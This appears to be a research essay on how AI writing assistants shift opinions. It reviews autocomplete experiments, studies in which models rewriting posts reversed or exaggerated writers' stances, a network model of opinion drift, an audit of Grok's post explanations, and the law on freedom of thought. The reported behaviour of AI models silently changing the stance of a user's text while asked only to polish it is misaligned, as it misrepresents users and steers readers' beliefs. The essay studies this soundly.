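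| Biased scanning: suggested arguments come to mind more easily than others | The shift shrinks when people bring other arguments to mind | Before the survey, have half of the writers recall arguments they already knew for the other side |

New information probably explains some of the shift. P16 said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. But new information does not easily explain why autocomplete moved attitudes more than the list of arguments did. Jakesch and colleagues add that the assistant's influence appeared in participants' first sentences and stayed roughly constant, whereas persuasion by argument should build gradually. This point is weaker because it concerns the opinions in the posts, not attitudes, and because one good argument at the start could have had the same result.

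Some evidence also suggests that writers defer to the assistant. P1 thought the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic, and "kinda started believing in it". Most participants in the 2023 experiment also called the assistant knowledgeable, but they were asked after the task, so some may have thought it knowledgeable because they had come to agree with it. Jakesch and colleagues also consider a more social form of deference, in which people adapt to what the assistant seems to expect of them. They doubt that this had much effect, because they had presented the assistant as a tool and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to comply.

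Self-perception could explain why suggestions had a stronger influence on people who accepted them often, and why the Michigan team found that people who knew little about science funding shifted their opinions more. It could even explain a shift among people who accepted no suggestions. They still wrote essays, and if the suggestions affected the topics they chose, they could have inferred an opinion from their own sentences.

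Cognitive dissonance has had by far the largest direct test, though without AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They asked two groups of students to write essays supporting an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. They reminded one group that it was free to refuse and told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to examine. The usual version of the theory predicts more attitude change among people who feel free to refuse, because they cannot blame the essay on an order.

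Students who received the reminder rated their freedom to decline the essay at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who did not. Yet the two groups' attitudes to the policy afterwards were almost identical (d = -0.03). Students who freely argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26). That is close to the effect of the opinionated assistants on attitudes in 2023, and it shows that writing for one side can shift an attitude without any software.

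Arguing against their own view made the students more uncomfortable and conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those free to refuse, the students who felt more uncomfortable were less favourable to the policy. If discomfort drove the change in opinion, one would expect the opposite. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings. They consider the discomfort evidence against self-perception, which does not involve discomfort, but students could feel uncomfortable during that process without the discomfort causing the change in opinion. They also could not rule out that students had persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons.

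Dissonance is also hard to apply to autocomplete because the interviewed writers mostly accepted sentences they agreed with or at least did not object to, so few had much inconsistency to resolve. It could still contribute among people whose assistant opposed their view.

*Reactive Writers* cites research suggesting that people persuade themselves more effectively when they feel in control, but in the replication, the students who felt freer changed their minds no more than the others. Feeling in control may therefore do more to explain why writers accept the suggestions than why their attitudes change. The comparison is imperfect, since being free to refuse to write an essay is different from being free to delete a sentence.

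Biased scanning fits the widest range of findings, but all the evidence for it is indirect. It would explain why suggested topics appear in self-written text and how people's opinions could shift even if they accept none of the suggested text. P1 described something like this, saying that after the critical suggestions, "I started thinking less about the pros." The explanation also allows for resistance, because the suggestions that P5 received brought counterarguments to mind. It has more trouble accounting for the result with the list of arguments, which should also have made one side easier to recall, unless repetition during writing makes the difference. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* reports two experiments from 1977 that tested an older version of the idea, in which higher pay leads people to engage more with arguments against their own view and so to change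 their minds. Pay affected neither their engagement nor their opinions. This is evidence against the claim about pay, but we can infer little from it about suggestions that appear whether or not the writer wants them.

Several of these processes may operate together, or different ones may affect different people. Separating them would take large samples. If one process accounted for half of an effect of d = 0.2, removing it would lower the effect by 0.1. A simple comparison would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The total, about 3,140, is more than the two 2026 experiments had combined, though measuring attitudes beforehand would reduce the number needed.

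## AI rewriting, shifted stances and public opinion

The autocomplete experiments used assistants that researchers had told to take a side. Most people use ordinary assistants, often to improve a text without changing its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can improve posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. They then modelled the effect of a model shifting many people's posts slightly in the same direction. For more than two years, the professional network LinkedIn offered a button for improving posts, which it discontinued in 2026.

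### Scoring the stance of a post

The researchers took human-written texts from two collections that others had labelled by stance. One contains Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from the web on eight topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Together they cover 13 topics. Nine models rewrote the Twitter posts and turned the sentences into new posts. The researchers used the system instruction to tell each model to keep "the user's voice and meaning", and the request to ask it to improve the text, make it more engaging or polish it.

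To measure changes in stance, the researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists separately for texts labelled "in favour" and "against", then scored a new text by how much closer it was to one average than to the other. They combined five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined scorer put 87% of the human-written Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences on the correct side.

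The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before. In one post, a feminist wrote that trying to make the world better apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, changed this to "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

### Leans across the 13 topics

Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, shifted posts toward "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and toward "against" on the sixth, atheism. Results were broadly similar for the other models and for the web sentences, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear lean.

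Those averages include only rewritten posts that stayed on the writer's side, because a writer would probably not publish the opposite of what she meant. But the models reversed the stance of many other posts. The table shows how often Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, did this.

| Topic | Gemma: in favour → against | Gemma: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour |
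|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, so the high figures for small open models are a poor guide to what a typical user of a leading assistant would see. The scorer also makes mistakes. The researchers did not have people check the rewritten posts, and an embedding model might score a politely reworded attack on feminism as support. The smaller percentages could be mostly scoring errors. Errors are less likely to explain the gap between 0.4% and 60.8%, and some reversals are obvious. One writer posted "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The rewrite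 turned the sarcasm into sincere alarm and replaced the hashtag with #ClimateAction.

Party politics does not easily explain the pattern, because Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump. A preference for positive wording might explain part of it, since a more upbeat post about a person or cause tends to sound more supportive. On atheism, the same preference could make posts sound more opposed, because many of the posts labelled "against" are expressions of faith. Gemma turned a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into one saying that his story "continues to inspire". The researchers did not test this explanation, and the models' political leanings probably matter too. When they added a sentence telling Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the bias changed as expected. With increasingly conservative instructions, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

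Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write a statement of its views on each topic, and scored the statements in the same way. These scores correlated moderately with the bias in the edits (r = 0.41). They account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias, so an assistant's stated views are a poor guide to how it will edit other people's opinions. Atheism was again an exception, because the models' statements were favourable to it but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

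### Longer texts and lighter edits

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether models also change the conclusions of longer texts. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them, and the researchers compared these revisions with those of three commercial models given the same drafts and comments. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, toward support for self-driving cars. Instructions to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar reduced this change but did not prevent it, as in the essay whose conclusion Claude Haiku altered. General revisions by the models also increased positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%, and removed 40–60% of the pronouns, often along with personal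 experience.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that AI polishing largely preserves meaning. They had three older models polish human-written texts and compared the embeddings before and after. On a measure where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Style changed much more, and writing complexity varied 21–50% less between texts. However, high overall similarity does not rule out a change of stance, because an essay can keep its subject, examples and most of its vocabulary while its last sentence changes from "not ready" to "ready". Tsirtsis and colleagues' scorer is better suited to finding such changes because it compares each text with examples from both sides.

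In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them free access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unassisted essays had been neutral (an invented figure), about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without AI.

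The increase does not show that the model made anyone's essay neutral. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and only 27 used it heavily. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The lighter users' essays resembled the control group's, which would be expected whether heavy use changed the text or undecided people became the heavy users.

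Peer reviews provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection tool classified as human-written and one that it classified as model-written. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human-written ones. They also mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often and focused less on clarity. Differences in paper quality can't explain these results, because the comparison used reviews of the same papers. However, reviewers who have a model write their reviews may already be less critical or less interested than those who don't.

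In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model one of 112 propositions and a position on a five-point scale, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it argue from that position. A separate call to the same model then read the argument and identified the position. None of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time under the default settings. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases but "agree" in only 14.7%, mostly because mild positions came out as strong ones.

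Some of this exaggeration arose when GPT-5.4 judged the arguments, not when it wrote them. Nine people labelled 100 of its arguments about whether society should abandon AI. When GPT-5.4 had been asked to disagree mildly, it usually labelled the result as strong disagreement, but the human majority did not. It made a worse error in writing the 20 arguments that were supposed to agree mildly with abandoning AI, all of which the human majority read as opposing it. This was only one proposition, and an unusual one for an AI model to argue, but it shows why tests of stance need human readers.

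### How readers judged the writers

For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Paul Röttger and colleagues recruited more than 10,000 readers. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom wrote about three political propositions. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the participant's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

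Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their changes were small. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own. They had already written their own paragraphs, so saving effort does not explain this preference. Participants in a paid study may check a text less carefully than people publishing under their own names, but these results suggest that the chance to edit is a weak safeguard.

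The readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 characteristics. The researchers compared the ratings of each writer's own paragraph with those of the AI version, leaving out cases in which the writer preferred her own text. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. The AI versions also seemed 23.4 points more informative, and the odds that readers put a writer in a higher category of education were 5.3 times as high.

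Writers welcomed some of these changes, such as sounding clearer, but most did not want to seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of seeming more extreme at 35 out of 100. The distortions were smaller when the model had more of the writer's own words. The average change across the 20 characteristics rated from 0 to 100 was 10.5 points when the model received only the rating, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

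"Distortion" here means a difference from the impression the writer's own paragraph gave, which may itself have been inaccurate. In about half the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. Someone with strong views who writes hesitantly might come across more accurately with AI help. Greater accuracy is a less plausible explanation for the apparent changes in education and income, because the same person wrote or approved both paragraphs.

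More extreme paragraphs seem to conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' finding of more neutral essays. The difference may arise because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, while some people in the essay experiment simply asked for an essay on the question. A model given no position may well present both sides, while a model given one may state it more forcefully. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in topic, model and method of measurement.

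If AI makes supporters and opponents of a policy sound more extreme by the same amount, the two sides seem further apart, but the average opinion expressed does not change. The average changes only if the edits favour one side overall, which Tsirtsis and colleagues found they did on many topics.

To test whether AI-assisted text changed readers' own views, Röttger and colleagues also asked 7,996 new readers how much they agreed with propositions before and after reading a paragraph. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than the human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had distorted readers' impressions most and close to zero where it had distorted them least. However, the AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the larger difference may partly reflect unpersuasive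 human paragraphs rather than a persuasive effect of distortion.

### How a small bias could spread through a network

These studies measured changes in texts, in readers' impressions and, over a few minutes, in individual readers' opinions. Nobody has measured a resulting change in the opinion of a whole population. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled such a change mathematically, extending a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Researchers have tested the original model in experiments and against real-world data, but they have not tested the extended version, which adds AI.

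Everyone in the model starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. The same four steps then repeat:

1. Each person writes a post that expresses their current opinion.
2. The AI edits the post and moves the opinion in it part of the way toward a fixed point.
3. Each person reads the edited posts of their neighbours, meaning the people who influence them on the network, and takes those posts for the writers' real opinions.
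4. Each reader forms a new opinion by mixing their own initial opinion with the average of what their neighbours appear to think.

In its simplest form, the model needs two equations:

opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

reader's new opinion = λ × reader's initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in neighbours' edited posts

The symbol m is the weight that the edited post gives to the writer's opinion, and ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that its edits leave unchanged. Stubbornness, λ (lambda), is the weight that people keep giving to their initial opinion. Both m and λ lie between 0 and 1.

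If the AI edited everyone's initial opinion just once, the average would move by the one-off bias:

one-off bias = (1 − m) × (ν − average initial opinion)

Repeated rounds turn this into a long-run shift:

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The fraction is the amplification factor. This formula holds if everyone uses the AI, everyone is equally stubborn, and each person's total influence on others equals the total influence others have on them.

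Suppose that λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, the AI's neutral point is 0.7 and the average initial opinion is 0.45, slightly against a proposal. The one-off bias is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.05. The amplification factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59. The long-run shift is therefore about 0.08, and the average settles at 0.53, slightly in favour, instead of staying at 0.45 as it would without the AI.

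The change happens gradually. After one round, the average is 0.485, because people still give 30% of the weight to their initial opinion. They then write posts expressing their new opinions, and the AI shifts those posts too. The average reaches 0.505 after the second round and 0.516 after the third. Each step is smaller than the last because people keep giving weight to their initial opinions.

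A network amplifies a bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in the example requires λ to be below about 0.44. With λ at 0.5, the same one-off bias of 0.05 would produce a long-run shift of only 0.04. Since m is always less than 1, the network in this version of the model cannot amplify any AI's bias if people give half or more of the weight to their initial opinions. The result depends heavily on how stubborn people are, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

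### What the simulations assume

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran less simplified simulations, using the connections between about 81,000 Twitter users, as well as smaller and larger networks from Facebook and Google Plus. They replaced the simple equation for the AI's edits with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits on each topic. The average opinion moved in the direction of Gemma's bias. When 60% of users adopted the AI, the shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

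The factor of 8.9 is the maximum across the populations tested, and it multiplies the one-off bias. If that bias is only 0.01, the average moves by less than a tenth of the scale. In the simpler formula, a factor that large would require people to give their initial opinion a weight of about 0.1 or less. The simulations do not follow that formula exactly, but their shifts were also larger when people were less stubborn.

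The connections in these networks were real, but the researchers assigned each user an initial opinion at random. Adopters let the AI edit every post and never rejected a change. Readers took each post at face value, and no news events or other media affected anyone. In a further version, people became less stubborn as their peers' opinions moved away from their own, and used the AI less as their opinions became stronger. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias.

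Some of the model's assumptions are more realistic than they may seem. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited, and the three AI models tested mostly distorted impressions in the same direction, so the errors might not cancel out when people use competing assistants. The model also omits the change in writers' own attitudes seen in the autocomplete experiments, and including it could make the shift larger. But a reader whose opinion moves by a point or two after one paragraph will not necessarily keep moving after hundreds, and people who notice that many posts sound alike may start to discount them.

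The model also assumes that who influences whom stays the same. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) found that AI suggestions can change these connections. They had 711 Americans discuss a political topic in small online groups for four rounds of three minutes, with a chance to switch groups after each round. GPT-4o suggested messages to some participants. When the suggestions took account of the other members' views and were aimed at finding common ground, people with different opinions became more likely to share a group. Suggestions that only reinforced the participant's own view had no significant effect on this measure.

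Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance during the session, although AI wrote 45% of the messages in one assisted condition and 37% in the other. This suggests that a large amount of AI text may not quickly change people's minds. The result does not contradict Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, because the suggestions supported each participant's existing position rather than pushing everyone toward the same side. A direct test would have to give many connected users an assistant with the same lean, leave a comparable network without it, and track opinions in both for weeks.

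### The guideline behind a lean on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined whether a platform's own choices can introduce a bias. They audited "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to give readers background on a post. The feature is not a writing assistant, because it does not write or edit posts, but it can affect how readers understand them.

X publishes the instructions for this feature. The researchers used them to have Grok explain each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times. Each explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

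For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, most claims supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated claims about the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

The instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response. The researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the test. Only one made a significant difference to the lean: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for unapologetically independent in one's opinions.) Including this guideline increased the gap in support by 20 points. Without it, the lean was too small to distinguish from zero.

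A statement from the University of Oxford (2026) attributes the imbalance to the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. The experiment can't isolate the effect of that instruction, because the researchers removed the whole guideline, including the request for "based" insights. The audit also covered only one topic and 78 posts from 2016, and it recreated the feature through Grok's programming interface instead of testing it on X. Still, the comparison of the same posts with and without the guideline is good evidence that the guideline caused most of the lean in this test.

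The guideline does not mention abortion and tells Grok to remain objective. Its writer may not have intended to favour either side, and a reader could not tell from the text which side it favoured. The researchers could trace the lean to this guideline only because X had published the instructions. From Grok's explanations alone, they could only have measured the lean.

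## What the right to freedom of thought protects

The experiments recorded what people wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards, but Article 18 of the Covenant protects thought. International courts have hardly discussed that word. The closest thing to an official interpretation is *General comment No. 22*, in which the UN Human Rights Committee says the right covers thoughts on every subject.

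The Committee also writes there that nobody may force a person to reveal her thoughts. It says coercion includes threats of violence or criminal penalties, as well as policies with "the same intention or effect", such as restricting people's access to education, medical care or jobs because of their beliefs. Since the effect alone can be enough, a government cannot defend such a policy by saying it never meant to change anyone's mind. Article 18(2), the clause on coercion, mentions only religion and belief, but the Committee gives the same protection to people whose beliefs are not religious. It does not discuss influence that involves no threat, penalty or loss.

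### Four proposed components

Shaheed's 2021 report to the General Assembly was the first attempt within the UN to describe the whole right. Drawing on case law and commentary, he proposed four "possible attributes" of the right, which do not bind states. He asked the UN's human rights bodies to clarify the right themselves, for example in a new general comment.

**The right not to reveal one's thoughts** comes directly from General comment No. 22. Shaheed adds that this right arguably includes staying silent without explaining why.

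**People may not be punished for their thoughts.** According to Shaheed, these include beliefs, desires, fantasies and intentions that a person never carries out. The right applies whether or not the authorities have identified the thought correctly. For example, police violate it if they detain a man because software has inferred from his browsing that he sympathises with rebels, even if he doesn't.

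**Not having one's thoughts impermissibly altered.** Parents, advertisers and governments influence what people think all the time, so the difficulty is deciding which influence is impermissible. Shaheed describes three kinds of alteration that may violate the right. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification changes the brain directly, for example through drugs or electrical stimulation without consent, and the victim may not know about it. Manipulation works through a person's ordinary psychological processes but takes control of them. Only coercion appears in the wording of Article 18, and the drafters did not want the term to cover "moral or intellectual persuasion". For manipulation, Shaheed relies on "a growing body of legal scholarship".

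**An environment that supports thinking** is the least certain component of the right. Shaheed reports that nobody is sure what it would require of states, and that some of the people he consulted feared governments would use such a duty to justify controlling the media or running re-education campaigns. The Human Rights Committee's decision in *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan* offers some support for this component. The claimant had asked for the government's death penalty statistics, and the Committee held that the "right to freedom of thought and expression" includes access to information that the state holds. However, the Covenant does not combine the two rights in this way. The phrase resembles the wording of the American Convention on Human Rights, which puts thought and expression in one article and apparently does not make either absolute.

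### Forced conversion in South Korea

The most important international decision on altering a person's thoughts is the UN Human Rights Committee's *Yong-Joo Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). In the 1980s, Kang handed out pamphlets criticising South Korea's military government and illegally visited North Korea. A Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 1986 for espionage and other offences, relying on confessions that he said interrogators had obtained by torture. The prison authorities classified him as a communist, a label he rejected, and kept him in solitary confinement for 13 years.

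He complained about the "ideology conversion system", which offered prisoners better treatment only if they changed their political opinions. Parole examiners also checked whether a prisoner had "converted". In 1998 the government replaced the system with an oath to obey the law, which it described as voluntary. The Committee found the oath coercive, as the old system had been. It held that South Korea had violated Articles 18(1) and 19(1), each together with Article 26, which bans discrimination.

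The system offered Kang rewards such as parole, a very strong incentive for a man alone in a cell, so influence can be coercive without an explicit threat. Kang refused to convert, so a state can violate these rights by trying to change someone's opinions, even if it fails.

The Committee's reasoning is weaker than its result. It observed that South Korea had not shown the system to be necessary for any purpose that permits limits under Articles 18 and 19, and that the system restricted "freedom of expression and of manifestation of belief". A tribunal would assess a limit on speech this way. But freedom of thought is absolute, so if the system interfered with inner thought, no purpose could have justified it and the Committee did not need to look for one. The decision is good authority against pressuring prisoners to change their politics, but it does not show how the Committee would apply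 an absolute right.

### The right to hold opinions

Article 19(1) of the Covenant protects the right to hold opinions separately and just as strictly. The UN Human Rights Committee writes in *General comment No. 34* that the Covenant permits "no exception or restriction" to this right, as it had in *General comment No. 10* (1983). The right covers political, scientific, historic, moral and religious opinions, and includes the freedom to change an opinion "whenever and for whatever reason" a person freely chooses. Citing Kang's case, the Committee also prohibits any effort to coerce people into holding or giving up an opinion.

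According to a United Nations record of the debate, Committee member Ruth Wedgwood argued that a state might want to keep Nazis out of its police force, and so should be able to enter a reservation to Article 19(1). A reservation is a statement by which a state joins a treaty but excludes part of it. Her colleague Fabián Salvioli replied that a paragraph worded like Article 19(1) could not possibly allow restrictions. The Committee followed his view, and its published comment rules out reservations to the paragraph.

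The Covenant's drafters said only that the words "thought" and "opinion" were close in meaning but not identical. Shaheed quotes a commentary that calls thought a process and opinion its result. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, describe opinions as value judgements and therefore as one kind of thought. They see little need for a precise boundary, because the Covenant protects both equally.

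For software that steers opinions, however, the choice between freedom of thought and freedom of opinion could matter. A person who relies on Article 19(1) does not have to prove that a view on a public question is a "thought", since the Committee includes all forms of opinion. The evidence also fits Article 19(1) better, because the autocomplete experiments measured opinions in a survey and did not measure attitudes while people were still writing. The article's phrase "without interference" also seems to cover more than coercion.

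The right's full scope is unknown. The Committee's examples of violations are arrest, imprisonment, harassment, intimidation and stigmatisation, all of which the victim would notice. Read literally, "without interference" would also forbid friends from arguing about politics, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

Freedom of thought may still be the better basis when an influence changes how a person reasons but not what she concludes. P7, a writer interviewed about reactive writing, changed emphasis more than position. If thought is the process and opinion the result, this is a change in thought.

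### How little the courts have decided

There are too few cases to settle these questions. Shaheed found that the Human Rights Committee had always dealt with complaints about freedom of thought under other rights, with "one possible exception", Kang's case. In two cases, the Committee found a violation of freedom of expression and then considered it unnecessary to examine freedom of thought.

The European Court of Human Rights has been just as reluctant. Benziger (2024), in *The Right to Freedom of Thought in the European Convention*, found no case in which freedom of thought was the main or only claim. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, who proposed including the right in the European Convention, wanted to protect suspects from police methods that deprive them of control over their "intellectual faculties". The Court now treats forced confessions under the prohibition of torture or the right to a fair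 trial.

The Court had an obvious opportunity to interpret freedom of thought in *Riera Blume and others v. Spain* (1999). The applicants belonged to what the authorities considered a sect, and had been detained for "de-programming", an attempt to undo their beliefs. The Court held that the detention was unlawful and saw no need to examine Article 9 separately. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), parents who objected to compulsory vaccination relied on their freedom of conscience. The Court remarked on its own initiative that their "freedom of thought and conscience" was potentially at stake, but dismissed this part of the case because they had not sufficiently substantiated it. Benziger sees the remark as a sign that the Court may be ready to give freedom of thought a role of its own, but it is weak evidence because the Court made it in passing and dismissed the complaint.

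National courts have done slightly more to define the right. O'Callaghan and Shiner (2025), in their *Introduction* to *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, compare eighteen countries and find that only the courts of Japan and Colombia have given the right specific content. The Supreme Court of Japan has identified four kinds of violation: compelling a person to have a thought, forbidding a thought, forcing a person to confess a thought, and compelling someone, such as a teacher, to indoctrinate others with "one-sided ideals and principles".

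Colombia's Constitutional Court said in a 2022 judgment that neither the state nor third parties may interfere with a person's "cognitive processes". This wording includes private parties and does not require a threat, so on its face it could cover a company's software. The judgment does not bind courts in other countries, and a court that applied the wording literally would still have to distinguish interference from everyday influence.

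In May 2025, two months after the Handbook was published, O'Callaghan and Shiner (2025) wrote in *How does the law protect our thoughts?* that international human rights courts had produced no significant developments on the distinct right, and that there was no consensus on what it protects. From the country reports, they concluded that the right prohibits at least indoctrination, punishment for thoughts, forced disclosure, unduly intrusive investigation of thoughts and "impermissible manipulation". The last item again leaves open which manipulation is impermissible.

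UN work since Shaheed's report has focused on neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or change brain activity. In 2022, the Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study the subject, and a draft report followed in February 2024. O'Callaghan and Shiner think this work could lead to a general comment on how Article 18 applies to neurotechnology. Software that changes minds through words may get less attention there than devices that act on the brain.

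### Broad and narrow readings

Scholars disagree most about which thoughts the right covers. On a broad reading, it covers any thought, whatever its subject or importance. Ligthart and colleagues associate this view with the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz and the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones. The reference to "all matters" in General comment No. 22 supports it. According to the Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, Bublitz has used the drafting history of Article 18 to argue that its drafters conceived freedom of thought as a particularly strong right. That helps explain why the right is absolute, but it does not show that the right covers every thought.

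In their chapter of the Handbook, McCarthy-Jones and the philosopher Joel Walmsley argue that some thinking takes place outside the head, in conversation or with the help of objects. They would give absolute protection to such "extended thought" when it relates to self-government, and to thinking aloud with others when its purpose is to find the truth. On this view, a half-written essay could be protected thought. O'Callaghan and Shiner doubt that the proposal would work in practice, because speech and behaviour affect other people, whose rights a court must also consider. Shaheed has a similar worry about treating diaries and search histories as thought, and points out that the right to privacy already gives them limited protection.

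Some definitions of "thought" are narrow. The lawyer Karl Josef Partsch confined it to political and social thought. C. D. de Jong confined it mainly to views with a major effect on how a person lives, such as views on politics, philosophy and science. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, instead excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. Her distinction could matter for the experiments, because a survey answer may record little more than an inclination.

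Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, defends what he calls the "Moderate view", which is close to de Jong's. He has two main arguments. First, the drafters of the Universal Declaration added "thought" to an earlier text on religion and conscience to protect political, scientific and philosophical views. Second, the European Court has repeatedly said that Article 9 covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Ligthart thinks political ideas will probably pass this test, but a preference for tea over coffee generally will not.

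Bublitz answers that the drafters never meant their examples to be a complete list, and Ligthart largely concedes this. The argument about the European Court is harder to resolve. Bublitz points out that its cases mostly concern how people act on their beliefs. A court has good reason to be strict in such cases, because a protected belief can exempt someone from duties that bind everyone else, such as military service, while a thought that stays in a person's head creates no such exemption.

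Ligthart replies that Article 9 contains a right to manifest only religion or belief, not thought, so the Court must mean inner thought when it applies its test to "freedom of thought". This is a strong argument from the text, but it relies heavily on a standard formula. Ligthart acknowledges that the Court has never applied the test in a case about protecting inner thought and has hardly explained its terms. Benziger rejects any such test for thought because she sees the right as protecting the inner process from which opinions and beliefs develop.

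The broad reading can extend the right to a wish about a child's name. In *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), parents complained that the authorities had refused to register the name they wanted for their child. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Court, accepted that their wish was a "thought" but dismissed the complaint. Ligthart reports that even Bublitz considers this interpretation of "thought" too broad.

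### Why a wide right is hard to keep absolute

On a broad reading of the right to freedom of thought, a witness's memory of a car crash is a thought, and under General comment No. 22, nobody may force her to reveal it. Yet courts order witnesses to describe their memories every day. Ligthart raises the same difficulty for compulsory schooling and coercive psychiatric treatment in prisons. The legal scholar Malcolm Evans had already warned that a broad right could prohibit advertising absolutely.

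If the right covered every thought, treated every influence as an interference and allowed no exceptions, much of ordinary life would be illegal, so at least one of these conditions has to be relaxed. Ligthart's Moderate view narrows the range of protected thoughts. Bublitz keeps the range wide but would count only serious interferences, judged mainly by their nature and by how intrusive the method is. The constitutions of Zambia and Mauritius provide that nobody shall be "hindered" in enjoying freedom of thought, which O'Callaghan and Shiner read as a lower threshold than interference, but they also allow limits on the right and let people consent to being hindered.

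Ligthart now thinks a threshold of seriousness may be a suitable way forward, which puts him closer to Bublitz than their dispute over "thought" suggests. He compares it to the threshold in Article 3 of the European Convention, whose absolute ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment applies only to treatment with a "minimum level of severity". That level depends on the treatment and its effects, the victim's age, sex and health, and the circumstances. For thought, Ligthart and his colleague Naomi van de Pol suggest considering the mental impact, the method, the person's vulnerability and the context.

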